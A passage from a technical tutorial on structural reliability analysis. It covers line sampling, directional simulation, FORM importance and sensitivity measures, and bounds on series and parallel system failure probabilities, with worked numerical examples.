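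Independent tests support the general complaint. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) reports that subset simulation missed the design point's neighbourhood in 77 of 100 runs on a function whose steepest direction changes with distance from the origin. Kinnear and DiazDelaO found a similar split with a related method. They say the mean of many runs may be acceptable, but a single run is of little use because the two clusters of estimates are so far apart.

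They accept the diagnosis but do not go back to using gradients. Their method runs one chain at a time and keeps it away from regions that earlier chains have explored. It tests whether two points belong to different regions by running the model at their midpoint and checking whether the system is safer there than at both points. It then fits a mixture of sampling densities to the failures. Gerasimov and Vořechovský argue that subset simulation relies on the slope of g, just as design-point searches do, and that repeating it may not help if every run starts from the origin.

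In Breitung's example, HL-RF goes from the origin to s = 6 in a single step and stops there, so it would confirm the wrong answer from subset simulation. Nearly all further starts drawn from the input distribution would do the same. But about a third of starts spread evenly around a circle of radius 6 lead to the true design point at s = −5. Breitung proposes a similar method, which runs a fresh search for the lowest g on each of a series of nested spheres. He concedes that this takes more computation than subset simulation.

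## Sampling along lines and directions

A sample drawn around the design point shows only whether one combination of inputs fails. A search along a line finds where failure begins, and the normal distribution then gives the exact probability of the part of the line beyond that point. Line sampling applies this idea to parallel lines, and directional simulation to rays from the origin.

### Line sampling

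Papaioannou and Straub (2021), in *Combination line sampling for structural reliability analysis*, trace line sampling to Hohenbichler and Rackwitz, who used it in 1988 to correct first-order estimates. Koutsourelakis, Pradlwarter and Schueller (2004), in *Reliability of structures in high dimensions, part I*, developed it into a method of its own for structures with a large number of random inputs. It works as follows:

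1. Choose a unit vector α that points towards failure, called the important direction. The direction of the design point is the natural choice.
2. Draw a standard normal vector u and remove its component along α, which leaves the sideways position u⊥ = u − (α·u)α.
3. Starting from u⊥, move parallel to α and find the distance c at which g reaches zero.
4. Record Φ(−c), the failure probability on that line.
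5. After N lines, take the average of the recorded values as the estimate of p_f. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N.

The method can be tried by hand on the surface u₂ = 3 + 0.1u₁², with α pointing along u₂. Each line then has a fixed u₁ and meets the surface at c = 3 + 0.1u₁². Suppose the random draws give these four lines:

| u₁ | c | Φ(−c) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 3.169 | 0.000765 |
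| −0.4 | 3.016 | 0.001281 |
| 0.2 | 3.004 | 0.001332 |
| 1.1 | 3.121 | 0.000901 |

The average is 0.00107, 2.5% above the exact value of 0.001044. The standard error is 13%, so such a close result is partly luck. About ten lines are enough for a 10% error, compared with 390 samples around u*.

The estimates scatter only because c varies from line to line. If the surface is flat and α is perpendicular to it, every line gives c = β, so a single line gives the exact answer, Φ(−β), and the variance is zero.

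### A poor direction

The estimate is correct on average for any α. The position along α is a standard normal variable independent of the position perpendicular to α, so averaging the exact failure probability on each line over all lines gives p_f. A poor direction only increases the scatter of the estimate, because some lines then meet the surface much sooner than others.

For a flat surface at β = 3, line sampling with a direction 10° off needs 37 lines for a 10% error. It needs about 210 lines at 20°, 820 at 30° and 4,400 at 45°. Line sampling is roughly as sensitive to a bad search as sampling around the design point. If the search stops one unit to the side of u*, the direction is 18° off, and line sampling takes about 170 lines, or about 1,000 runs at six runs per line. Sampling around the point where the search stopped takes about 1,100 runs.

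### Many inputs

Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, warned that methods that work well with few inputs may become impractical with many. Line sampling can avoid this problem because additional inputs don't reduce its performance if the surface is nearly flat in their directions. It can also handle a surface that bends gently in hundreds of directions at once, a case in which FORM fails.

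In *Advanced Line Sampling for Efficient Robust Reliability Analysis*, de Angelis, Patelli and Beer (2014) tested line sampling on a problem with up to 500 normal inputs, each with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Failure occurred whenever the input vector was longer than a set limit. With 500 inputs, the design point is at β = 7.78, so FORM gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Plain Monte Carlo gave 0.0042. Line sampling used 711 runs and gave 0.0036, with a coefficient of variation of 18%.

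FORM fails here because hardly any samples are near the axis through the design point. A typical line is about 22 units from that axis, where the surface has curved back to a distance of only 2.8. Sampling around u* would not work either. Almost every sample would land in the failure region but have a tiny weight, and a thousand samples would typically give an estimate several hundred times too low.

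Standard line sampling took 211 runs plus one per input in every case, from 4 to 500 inputs. This is consistent with using one finite-difference gradient to set the direction, then running the same number of line searches in each case.

### Updating the direction during the run

De Angelis and colleagues proposed advanced line sampling, which makes two changes to line sampling. It processes neighbouring lines one after another and starts each search at the distance found on the previous line. It also turns α towards any point where a line meets the surface closer to the origin than the point where the current direction meets it. Results from earlier lines remain valid, so the program keeps them.

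One test used a finite-element model of a six-storey building with 244 random inputs, where failure meant overstressing a top-floor column. Standard line sampling used 30 lines and 180 model runs, and estimated the failure probability at 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ with a coefficient of variation of 7.6%. The new method used 62 runs and estimated it at 1.42 × 10⁻⁴ with a coefficient of variation of 9.2%. Neither count can include a finite-difference gradient to set the first direction, which would take another 244 runs. Setting the direction could therefore take more runs than the sampling.

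Papaioannou and Straub noticed that the final average gives lines from a poor early direction as much weight as later ones, although the early lines' results scatter more. Their combination line sampling computes a separate estimate for each direction and weights it by N_k Φ(−d_k), where N_k is the number of lines in direction k and d_k is the distance from the origin to the surface along that direction. This requires no extra model runs.

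On a curved surface with two inputs and a starting direction 45° off, the new weights reduced the coefficient of variation after 50 lines from 21% to 7%. When the starting direction was only 18° off, they reduced it from 7% to 6%. The method also helped on a function with six inputs and a rapidly oscillating noise term. The noise reversed the sign of the gradient at the origin for four of the inputs, so the starting direction pointed toward greater strength, which makes failure less likely. After 150 lines, the coefficient of variation was 84% with that direction fixed, 21% when the direction was updated, and 14% when the new weights were used as well.

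In theory, the best weights are inversely proportional to each estimate's variance. Papaioannou and Straub advise against computing these variances from the samples, because a low estimate tends to come with a low sample variance and would get too much weight. Their proof that the combined estimate is unbiased treats the weights as fixed. In practice the weights depend on the results along the lines, so a small bias is possible.

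Updating the direction helps less as inputs are added. In the 500-input test, a typical line meets the surface more than 22 units from the origin, so it has almost no chance of improving on a direction that reaches the surface at 7.78 units.

Dang, Valdebenito and colleagues (2023), in *Structural reliability analysis by line sampling*, compared ten versions of the method and concluded that these suit only problems with weak to moderate nonlinearity. Their own version fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the distances already found. The model attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose the next line.

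### Directional simulation

Directional simulation needs no important direction. It has four steps:

1. Draw a standard normal vector and divide it by its length, which gives a unit vector a with every direction equally likely.
2. Move outwards from the origin along a and find the radius r at which failure begins.
3. Record the probability that a standard normal vector is longer than r. With n inputs its squared length has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, so this is P(χ²ₙ > r²).
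4. Average the recorded values over all directions. A direction that never reaches failure counts as zero.

With two inputs, the probability in step 3 is e^(−r²/2). On the surface u₂ = 3 + 0.1u₁², a ray straight up meets the surface at a distance of 3 and contributes 0.0111. A ray 30° to the side meets it at 3.90 and contributes 0.00049. Rays more than 42° to the side, about three quarters of all directions, never meet it and contribute nothing. Because the contributions vary so much, reaching a 10% error takes about 690 directions.

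The method works best when failure can occur in many directions. If every point outside a circle of radius 3 fails, every ray gives 0.0111, so one ray is enough. Line sampling would need about 2,800 lines, because the rare lines that miss the circle fail along their whole length and contribute 1.

Some structural models return r directly. Ditlevsen and Bjerager (1989), in *Plastic Reliability Analysis By Directional Simulation*, studied the plastic collapse of frames and trusses, where an optimisation, often a linear programme, replaces the search. One direction then takes the same mechanical computation as one plain Monte Carlo sample. Bjerager (1988), in *Probability Integration by Directional Simulation*, also recommended the method as a check on FORM and SORM.

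Directional sampling loses its advantage as inputs are added, because the length of a standard normal vector becomes predictable. With 100 inputs the length is about 10, give or take 0.7, so the direction nearly determines whether the vector lies in the failure region. Averaging over the length then removes little of the scatter. For a flat surface at β = 3, reaching a 10% error takes about 510 directions with two inputs, 8,900 with ten and 46,000 with 100. Each direction usually takes several runs, while plain Monte Carlo needs 74,000 runs in total, regardless of the number of inputs.

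### Several crossings, or none

Both methods are unbiased only if the search finds every crossing that matters. A line that enters the failure set at c₁ and leaves it at c₂ contributes Φ(−c₁) − Φ(−c₂), and a line that is safe throughout contributes 0. In *Adapted line sampling and neural networks for evaluating the info-gap robustness*, Ajenjo, Ardillon and colleagues wanted the probability that a penstock (a pipe that carries water to a hydroelectric turbine) breaks in a given year after surviving until then. Each line in their problem had either two crossings or none.

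de Angelis and colleagues note that counting only the first crossing can only overestimate the probability. This is true if later crossings lead back to safety, but not if the line also fails in the opposite direction. For the part that cracks from either heat or cold, a search towards heat alone gives half the true probability, and a search in both directions gives all of it.

For directional simulation, Ansys' *Directional Sampling (DS)* accepts the closest crossing as a reasonable approximation, because the probability density falls with distance. The software searches for this crossing by bisection, out to eight standard deviations. The average structure must be safe, but g need not be smooth or continuous. A Newton search needs fewer runs when g is smooth, but it can go wrong where g jumps or plateaus.

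### Directional importance sampling

When failure lies on one side, most directions contribute little to the estimate, so several methods draw more directions where failure is likely and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In *Reliability assessment of structural system based on a directional importance sampling simulation*, Okuda, Yonezawa and colleagues first measure the distance to the failure surface in a grid of directions, then sample more often in directions where that distance is short.

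*An Adaptive Directional Importance Sampling method for structural reliability* (Grooteman, 2011) combines directional simulation with a quadratic approximation of g. The method searches the approximation along every direction and runs the real model only where the surface appears almost as close as the nearest point found so far. The 14 test problems took 28 to 148 runs each, with errors of up to 16%. A problem with four equally important design points took 28 runs, compared with 448 for ordinary directional simulation, and one with ten inputs took 116, compared with 11,216. Grooteman recommends the method for up to about 40 inputs, since a full quadratic in 40 variables has 861 coefficients.

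*Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (Cheng, Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) describes a method for more inputs that finds the useful directions by making failure more common. The method triples the standard deviation of every input in u-space, collects about 150 failures by plain Monte Carlo and keeps their directions. If failures are still too rare, it uses subset simulation for this first stage instead. It then reduces the standard deviations to their true values in one or more steps, and at each step uses the crossings along the current directions to compute how much the failure probability falls.

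In one of their tests, the failure probability was 3.71 × 10⁻⁵ and many rays crossed the surface more than once. A search that stopped at one crossing gave an average estimate of 5.09 × 10⁻⁶, about a seventh of the correct value, with a reported coefficient of variation of 11%. A search for all crossings gave 3.77 × 10⁻⁵ but needed about 3,500 runs instead of 1,250.

### Choosing between lines, directions and points

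The table gives the number of samples, lines or directions needed for a 10% error at β = 3. The samples around u* have unit variance, and the lines run in the direction of the design point.

| Surface | Samples around u* | Lines | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 2 inputs | 339 | 1 | 510 |
| Flat, 100 inputs | 339 | 1 | 46,000 |
| u₂ = 3 + 0.1u₁² | 390 | 10 | 690 |
| u₂ = 3 − 0.1u₁² | 1,010 | 110 | 290 |
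| Circle of radius 3 | Unreliable | 2,800 | 1 |

These are counts of samples and lines, which take different numbers of model runs. A sample around u* takes one run, while a line takes six to eight in standard programs, according to de Angelis and colleagues. On the fourth surface, 110 lines would therefore take 660 to 880 runs, more than the 330 needed for sampling around u* with a spread adjusted to the curvature.

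Sampling around u* also requires completing the search for u* first, usually with a gradient at every step. Line sampling can start from one gradient at the origin, and directional simulation needs no gradient. Line sampling is usually the best of the three when there are many inputs and one main way to fail. Directional simulation suits problems with a handful of inputs and failure in several directions.

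A structure with many inputs and several ways to fail needs several important directions. Multidomain line sampling is a version of line sampling for linear structures under random loads. *Estimation of first excursion probability* (2022) applies it to several failure criteria at once. *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026) also uses a separate direction for each part of the limit-state surface.

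## Reading which inputs drive the failure

The search for the design point gives a direction α as well as a distance β, and the direction shows which inputs matter most for the failure. The squared components of α are the importance factors:

α_i² = (u_i* / β)².

The importance factors sum to 1 because α is a unit vector. For the rope, α = (−0.6, 0.8), so the factors are 0.36 for strength and 0.64 for load.

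Near the design point, g(u) ≈ |∇g|(β − α·u). The u_i are independent and each has variance 1, so the variance of this linear function is |∇g|² times the sum of the α_i², and α_i² is the share that comes from u_i. For the rope, the function is R − S, with variance 9 + 16 = 25, and the load contributes 16/25, or 64%, of it. Nearly every rope that breaks is both weaker and more heavily loaded than average, so this does not mean that the load causes 64% of the failures.

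### A beam with three uncertain inputs

Sørensen (2004), in *First order reliability methods*, works through the example of a six-metre beam with a load P at its centre. The load, the material's stiffness E and the cross-section's shape constant I are all normally distributed. The beam fails if it sags by more than a hundredth of its length, so g = 48EI − 3600P. The search gives β = 3.15.

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Value at the design point | α | α² |
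|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load P (kN) | 2 | 0.6 | 3.14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Stiffness E (10⁷ kN/m²) | 2 | 0.3 | 1.33 | −0.71 | 0.51 |
| Shape constant I (10⁻⁵ m⁴) | 2 | 0.2 | 1.78 | −0.36 | 0.13 |

A positive α means that high values of the input lead towards failure, and a negative α means that low values do. The factors describe the beam close to failure. A tangent at the means would give I a share of 0.22 instead of 0.13. I is multiplied by E, which is a third below its mean at the design point, so variation in I has less effect there.

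### Changing a mean or a spread

Suppose some parameter p of the problem changes slightly. At the old design point, g changes by (∂g/∂p)dp. Because g changes by |∇g| per unit of distance along α, the surface moves by that amount divided by |∇g|, and

dβ/dp = (∂g/∂p) / |∇g|.

The search has already computed |∇g|, so the only new quantity is one partial derivative. For an independent normal input, x_i = μ_i + σ_iu_i, and the formula becomes

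dβ/dμ_i = −α_i/σ_i and dβ/dσ_i = −βα_i²/σ_i.

By the second result, a 1% increase in an input's standard deviation lowers β by a percentage equal to the input's importance factor, α_i². If better quality control cut the standard deviation of E by 10%, β would rise by 5.1% to 3.31, and the first-order failure probability would fall by 43%, from 0.00082 to 0.00047. The same cut for I would lower the failure probability by only 13%. Raising the mean load by 5% would lower β by 0.10 and increase the failure probability by 40%.

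The general formula also works for constants in g. Sørensen finds that making the beam 1% longer lowers β by about 2%.

A design can become safer, as measured by β, when an input's standard deviation increases and its mean stays fixed. *Sensitivity Weaknesses in Application of Some Statistical Distributions in 1st-Order Reliability Methods* (Sørensen and Enevoldsen, 1993) gives examples. This can happen with a lognormal load because widening the distribution at a fixed mean lowers its median. If the standard deviation is half the mean and β = 3, it happens when the load's importance factor is below about 0.025.

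### Fixing an input at its median

Analysts often want to replace a minor input by a constant. Henrik Madsen's omission factor, published in 1988, gives the resulting error in β. Setting u_i to 0 leaves β − α·u with the same mean, but its standard deviation drops from 1 to √(1 − α_i²). The new index is therefore β/√(1 − α_i²), and the omission factor is

1/√(1 − α_i²).

The factor is never below 1, so fixing an input at its median makes the structure look safer than it is. For I the factor is 1.07, which would raise β to 3.37. Repeating the analysis with I fixed gives 3.33 instead, because the surface is slightly curved. The failure probability then appears to be 0.00043, about half the original estimate.

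Sørensen notes that the error in β is below 1% if |α_i| is less than 0.14. The error in the failure probability is larger, because a 1% increase in β lowers that probability by about 9% at β = 3 and 23% at β = 5. Fixing the input at its design-point value instead underestimates β, multiplying it by √(1 − α_i²).

### Dependent inputs

When inputs are dependent, α_i² describes the transformed variable u_i, which may combine several physical inputs. OpenTURNS's *Importance factors from FORM method* warns that α_i² can change with the order of the inputs. In Haukaas's example, α_i² for strength is 0 when strength comes first and 0.25 when it comes second.

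Both answers are correct, but they measure different things. In that example, knowing R alone does not help predict R − S, because a stronger structure also tends to carry a larger load. The uncertainty in strength that remains once the load is known accounts for a quarter of the variance of R − S.

OpenTURNS describes an alternative that computes the factors from the percentile-matched variables before removing their correlation. Der Kiureghian's γ² factors come from multiplying each input's slope at the design point by its standard deviation, squaring the results, and scaling the squares to sum to 1. Another option is to average α² over the possible orders of the inputs.

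| Measure | Strength | Load |
|---|---|---|
| α², strength first | 0 | 1 |
| α², load first | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Factors before removing the correlation | 0 | 1 |
| γ² | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average of α² over both orders | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The γ² factors do not depend on the order, but they leave out the information one input provides about another. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) gives an example with four lognormal inputs: a strength, a load and a model error for each. Adding correlations raised the failure probability from 0.0074 to 0.017, but the γ² percentages were the same as the α² percentages for independent inputs.

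### Sobol' indices of the failure event

Importance factors divide the variance of a linear function, but an engineer may care only about whether the structure fails. Sobol' indices, from general sensitivity analysis, can divide the variance of that yes-or-no outcome, which is p_f(1 − p_f). With independent inputs, the first-order index S_i is the share of this variance that learning input i alone would remove on average. The total-effect index T_i is the share that would remain on average if every input except i were known.

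Papaioannou and Straub (2021), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis and the FORM α-factors*, derived both indices for a flat surface. Imagine two structures that share the same value of input i but have independent values of all the others. Their positions along α have correlation α_i², and the variance removed by learning input i equals the probability that both fail, minus p_f². This gives

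S_i = [1/(p_f(1 − p_f))] ∫ φ₂(r) dr, for r from 0 to α_i²,

φ₂(r) = exp(−β²/(1 + r)) / (2π√(1 − r²)).

T_i is the same integral for r from 1 − α_i² to 1. Both indices increase with α_i², so they rank the inputs in the same order as the importance factors. But φ₂ rises steeply with r when β is large, which makes first-order indices small and total effects large. For the rope, the load has an importance factor of 0.64, a first-order index of 0.13 and a total effect of 0.97. The values for strength are 0.36, 0.03 and 0.87. Most of the variance comes from load and strength acting together, even though g has no interaction term.

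Papaioannou and Straub checked the formulas on a steel column with a failure probability of 8.35 × 10⁻⁵. The formulas gave indices close to the Monte Carlo values in the table.

| Input | α² | First-order index | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow load | 0.752 | 0.197 | 0.990 |
| Initial bend | 0.184 | 0.004 | 0.735 |
| Yield strength | 0.037 | 0.0005 | 0.360 |
| Permanent load | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.237 |
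| Stiffness | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.215 |

For a truss where FORM gave a failure probability of 0.028 instead of 0.043, the indices were less accurate but still ranked the inputs correctly. The paper advises against using the formulas for strongly nonlinear problems.

An input with a large total effect can still be fixed with little change in the failure probability. At p_f = 10⁻⁵, an input with α_i = 0.01 has a total effect of 0.025, but fixing it at its median changes the first-order failure probability by only 0.1%. The total effect reflects uncertainty in the outcomes of individual structures, and the resulting errors largely cancel in the overall probability.

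### The value of learning an input

Measuring an input is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision. Straub and colleagues consider an owner who can keep a structure, at an expected failure cost of p_f c_F, or replace it for c_r and remove practically all the risk. The owner should replace it if p_f exceeds c_r/c_F. For independent inputs and a flat surface, learning u_i changes the failure probability to

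p_f(u_i) = Φ((α_iu_i − β)/√(1 − α_i²)),

and the expected value of learning it is

V_i = ∫ |c_F p_f(u_i) − c_r| φ(u_i) du_i,

where the integral covers only the values of u_i that would change the decision.

Suppose a broken rope costs 1,000,000 and a replacement costs 10,000. The expected failure cost is 1,350, so the owner keeps the rope. Replacement would be justified if the failure probability rose above 1%, which would happen if the owner learned that the load exceeds 33.0 kN or that the strength is below 34.3 kN. Learning the load would be worth about 900 to the owner, roughly twice the 430 or so for learning the strength. If a replacement cost 100,000, the values would be about 270 and 22, a ratio of about 12, even though the importance factors would be the same.

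The paper's curves show the same effect. With c_r/c_F = 0.001, an input with α = 0.8 is worth twice as much as one with α = 0.35 when p_f is 0.001, and 34 times as much when p_f is 0.01. The ranking stays the same under these assumptions, but dependent inputs and a curved surface can change it. For a short column with a failure probability of 0.0094, axial force was the least valuable of four inputs at a cost ratio of 0.001 and the second most valuable at 0.1.

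The calculation for the column used only failures from an existing simulation. By Bayes' rule, the failure probability given x_i is p_f times the density of x_i among failures, divided by its ordinary density. In the four-input example, 100 failures were enough for a coefficient of variation between 6% and 22%. Where a regulation sets a maximum failure probability, Straub and colleagues suggest using that maximum in place of c_r/c_F. They also find that the relative values stay close to α_i² when the owner is choosing a dimension from a continuous range instead of deciding whether to replace.

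### When the factors mislead

If the failure boundary is curved, an input can have an importance factor of zero and still affect the failure probability. In the earlier example, failure occurs when u₂ reaches 3 − 0.1u₁². The design point is (0, 3), so u₁ has an importance factor of zero and an omission factor of 1, but fixing u₁ at zero lowers the failure probability from 0.00213 to 0.00135.

Systems with several design points pose a different problem. If a system fails when either u₁ or u₂ reaches 3, a search that finds only one design point assigns all the importance to one input, although the inputs are equally important. Kim and Song's generalized reliability importance measure addresses this by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the failure region.

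*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) tested FORM's importance factors on a strongly oscillating function of three inputs with six separate failure regions. FORM gave a failure probability of 0.54 instead of 0.006 and assigned all the importance to the second input, which had the smallest total effect (0.68, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for the others). The first-order indices were all below 0.07, so the inputs cause failure almost entirely through interactions.

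An alternative is to shift the mean or variance of one input and recompute the failure probability by reweighting the existing samples, without further model runs. Raising the mean of the first input nearly eliminated failure, while any substantial shift in the mean of the third made failure more likely. It is hard to decide which shifts are comparable when one input is normal and another is uniform.

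### Shapley effects

Shapley effects use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs, and a group's payoff is the share of the failure outcome's variance that learning the whole group would remove. An input's effect is the amount it adds to this share when it is learned after other inputs, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be learned. The effects are never negative and sum to 1, even when the inputs are dependent. For the original rope they are 0.55 for load and 0.45 for strength, closer together than the importance factors.

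Earlier methods for estimating these effects typically handled fewer than ten inputs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to more inputs using a single sample of failures. For each group of inputs, the method fits a density to the failures and compares it with the original density. It then averages over randomly chosen orderings of the inputs, since 30 inputs have too many orderings to try them all.

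The test case was a linear function of 30 correlated normal inputs with a failure probability of about 0.001. With 5,000 failures and 100 orders, a mixture of five normal distributions gave the most precise results overall and took less than 90 minutes. Normalizing flows took 26 hours and had difficulty estimating the largest effects.

The method did less well on a forest-fire model with ten inputs, where wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel had a correlation of −0.8. From 5,400 failures, three ways of fitting the densities gave similar Shapley effects, but none reached the reference values. The reported error bounds do not cover this kind of error because they measure scatter around the method's own average, not bias in the fitted densities. Even with more data, an input that the model does not use can have a positive Shapley effect because it is correlated with one that matters.

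## Combining many failure conditions

A building has many parts that can fail. Engineers call a structure a series system if any one failure condition is enough to bring it down, and a parallel system if all the conditions must occur together. A rope and the hook that holds it form a series system, because the weight falls if either fails. Two ropes that could each hold the weight alone form a parallel system.

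The g of a series system is the smallest of the individual g values, and the g of a parallel system is the largest. Running FORM on the smallest g finds only one design point, so if the rope and the hook have the same β, the result can be as little as half the true failure probability. Vrouwenvelder recommends running FORM on each condition separately and then combining the β values and direction vectors. A smooth function can have practically the same shape as the minimum, so banning the minimum from the formula for g would not solve the problem.

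### Cut sets

Most structures mix the two types. Ditlevsen and Madsen show that any such mixture is equivalent to a series system of parallel systems. Each parallel system is a minimal cut set, a group of parts that brings the structure down if all of them fail, but not if any one of them survives.

One example is a truss of ten bars with two crossing diagonals, which has one bar more than it needs to stay rigid. Four of the bars are indispensable, so each is a cut set by itself. The truss can lose any one of the other six bars but not any two, so each of the 15 pairs of those bars is also a cut set.

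This count uses only geometry. When a brittle bar breaks, the others immediately take over its load, which can break a second bar. The pair then fails about as often as its first bar does, so the spare bar adds little safety.

### How two conditions overlap

FORM replaces failure condition k with the linear condition α_k·u ≥ β_k. Both α₁·u and α₂·u are standard normal variables, and *System Reliability* (Haukaas, 2024) shows that their correlation is ρ = α₁·α₂.

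Suppose the rope's strength, the hook's strength and the load all have the same standard deviation, and the rope and hook each have β = 3. With the inputs in that order, the direction vectors are (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, −0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 0.5, which comes entirely from the shared load.

In the plane that contains both vectors, the two limit-state surfaces are straight lines, and both parts fail in the wedge beyond their crossing point. The distance along the first line to that point is

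β₂|₁ = (β₂ − ρβ₁) / √(1 − ρ²) = 1.5/0.866 = 1.73.

The quadrant beyond the first line and past the crossing point has probability Φ(−β₁)Φ(−β₂|₁), because perpendicular directions are independent. Here that is 0.00135 × 0.0416 = 0.0000562. When ρ is positive, the wedge is wider than a right angle, so it contains this quadrant. The quadrant and its counterpart on the second line together cover the wedge, so the joint probability lies between 0.0000562 and 0.0001124. When ρ is negative, the wedge fits inside both quadrants, so the smaller of the two products is an upper bound.

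Numerical integration gives 0.0000819. The table shows how the correlation affects two conditions with β = 3.

| Correlation | At least one fails (series) | Both fail (parallel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00270 | 0.0000018 |
| 0.5 | 0.00262 | 0.000082 |
| 0.9 | 0.00209 | 0.00061 |
| 1 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |

At a correlation of 0.5, wrongly assuming independence causes an error of only 3% in the failure probability of the series system, but underestimates that of the parallel system by a factor of 45. In the truss, if each bar has β = 3, the four indispensable bars contribute at most 0.0054 to the failure probability. The 15 pairs of bars add at most 0.00003 if the bars fail independently, but could add as much as 0.0012 if every correlation is 0.5.

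### Simple bounds and Ditlevsen's bounds

Let P_i be the probability of condition i. The failure probability of a series system is at least the largest P_i and at most the sum of all the P_i. If no correlation is negative, 1 − ∏(1 − P_i) is a slightly lower upper bound. Cornell published simple bounds of this kind in *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems* (1967). For the rope and hook, the lower bound is 0.00135 and the upper bound is 0.00270.

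Ove Ditlevsen's bounds of 1979 also use the joint probabilities P_ij. They take the conditions in sequence and ask how much each one adds to those before it:

lower bound: P₁ + Σ max(P_i − Σ P_ij, 0)
upper bound: Σ P_i − Σ max P_ij.

The outer sum in the lower bound and the second sum in the upper bound start at i = 2, and j runs over the conditions before i. For each i, the lower bound subtracts every overlap with an earlier condition, even where those overlaps coincide, while the upper bound subtracts only the largest overlap.

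With two conditions, both expressions reduce to P₁ + P₂ − P₁₂, so only P₁₂ is uncertain. The quadrant bounds on P₁₂ put the failure probability of the rope and hook between 0.00259 and 0.00264. With more conditions, the two expressions differ even if every P_ij is known exactly, as the table shows for β = 3 and correlations of 0.5.

| Conditions | Simple bounds | Ditlevsen's bounds | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
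| 2 | 0.00135–0.00270 | 0.00262 | 0.00262 |
| 3 | 0.00135–0.00404 | 0.00380–0.00389 | 0.00382 |
| 10 | 0.00135–0.0134 | 0.0098–0.0128 | 0.0110 |
| 100 | 0.00135–0.126 | 0.0118–0.127 | 0.056 |

From the 18th condition onwards, the overlaps sum to more than P_i, so adding conditions no longer raises the lower bound. With 100 conditions, the upper bound is no better than the simple one.

Structures are usually more reliable than this, which brings the two bounds closer together. Ditlevsen and Madsen treat a truss of 13 bars that fails if any bar breaks. For the whole truss to have a β of 4, each bar needs a β of 4.57 if the bars are independent. The bounds almost coincide for correlations up to about 0.5, and the β of the truss hardly changes over that range.

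The order of the conditions also affects the bounds. Suppose one condition has a correlation of 0.9 with each of three others, which have correlations of 0.81 among themselves, and β is 3 for all four. Taking the central condition first gives bounds of 0.00244 and 0.00357, while taking it last gives 0.00288 and 0.00401. Both pairs are valid, so the analyst can keep the larger lower bound, 0.00288, and the smaller upper bound, 0.00357. The analyst can find the best order for the upper bound by adding, at each step, the condition with the largest overlap with any condition already in the list. The lower bound has no equally simple rule, so trying several orders is worthwhile.

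*System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning* (Ditlevsen, 1982) proposed applying the bounds conditionally when correlations are strong. If a shared load causes the correlation, the analyst fixes the load at a series of values, computes the bounds for each and averages them. In the table above, fixing the load makes the failure conditions independent, so a single integral gives the values in the exact column.

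### The first-order system estimate

Once FORM has replaced every condition by a plane, the failure probability of the system is a value of the multivariate normal distribution. Let **β** be the list of reliability indices, R the matrix of correlations α_i·α_j, and Φ_m the joint distribution function of m standard normal variables with those correlations. Then

series system: p_f = 1 − Φ_m(**β**; R)
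parallel system: p_f = Φ_m(−**β**; R).

Haukaas credits this result to a 1983 paper by Hohenbichler and Rackwitz, among others. Φ_m generally requires numerical integration, but this takes no further runs of the structural model. Apart from the integration error, the only error comes from replacing curved surfaces with planes.

The series formula also works for a single curved surface with several design points, using one tangent plane at each. Ditlevsen and Madsen call this multi-point FORM. In multi-point SORM, each plane moves until the probability beyond it equals the second-order estimate. For the surface u₂ = 3 + 0.1u₁², the plane's distance from the origin increases from 3 to 3.07.

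The design point of a parallel system is the point nearest the origin where all the failure conditions hold. For two conditions with β = 3 and a correlation of 0.5, the conditions hold together in a wedge, and the design point is its corner, 3.46 from the origin. Φ(−3.46) is 0.00027, more than three times the true failure probability of 0.000082, because it counts everything beyond a single plane through the corner, including points outside the wedge. If the failure surfaces are curved, the planes that approximate them should touch them at this corner rather than at each condition's own design point, where the other condition may not hold.

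### Linear-programming bounds

Song and Der Kiureghian (2003), in *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming*, use optimisation to bound the system's failure probability. Each of the m conditions either occurs or does not, so there are 2ᵐ possible combinations, exactly one of which happens. The method treats the probabilities of these combinations as unknowns that are at least zero and sum to 1. Each known P_i or P_ij is a sum of some of these unknowns, and so is the system's failure probability. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest failure probability consistent with the known probabilities.

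This works for series, parallel and mixed systems, and it accepts partial information, such as an upper limit on one joint probability. The bounds are the tightest the information allows. For 3 or 10 conditions in the table above, they are the same as Ditlevsen's. For 100, the lower bound rises from 0.0118 to 0.0193 and the upper bound stays at 0.127. To get closer to the true value of 0.056, the analyst needs more than the single and pairwise probabilities.

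The main drawback of the linear program is its number of unknowns, which is 1,024 for 10 conditions and about a million for 20. *A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming* (Chang and Mori, 2014) relaxes the linear program to avoid this growth, and *Linear Programming by Delayed Column Generation for Bounds on Reliability* extends the method to larger systems. *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara) needs only ((m − 1)³ + m + 3)/2 unknowns for a series system with m conditions, or about 485,000 for 100 conditions. It proves that its bounds are the best possible for up to five conditions.

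### Sampling around several design points

Importance sampling also works for systems, provided the sampling density covers every important failure region. The usual choice is a mixture with one normal density at each design point, as in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020). For each sample, the analyst picks design point k with probability π_k and then proceeds as with a single design point, except that a failure now has the weight

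w(u) = 1 / Σ π_k exp(u_k*·u − β_k²/2).

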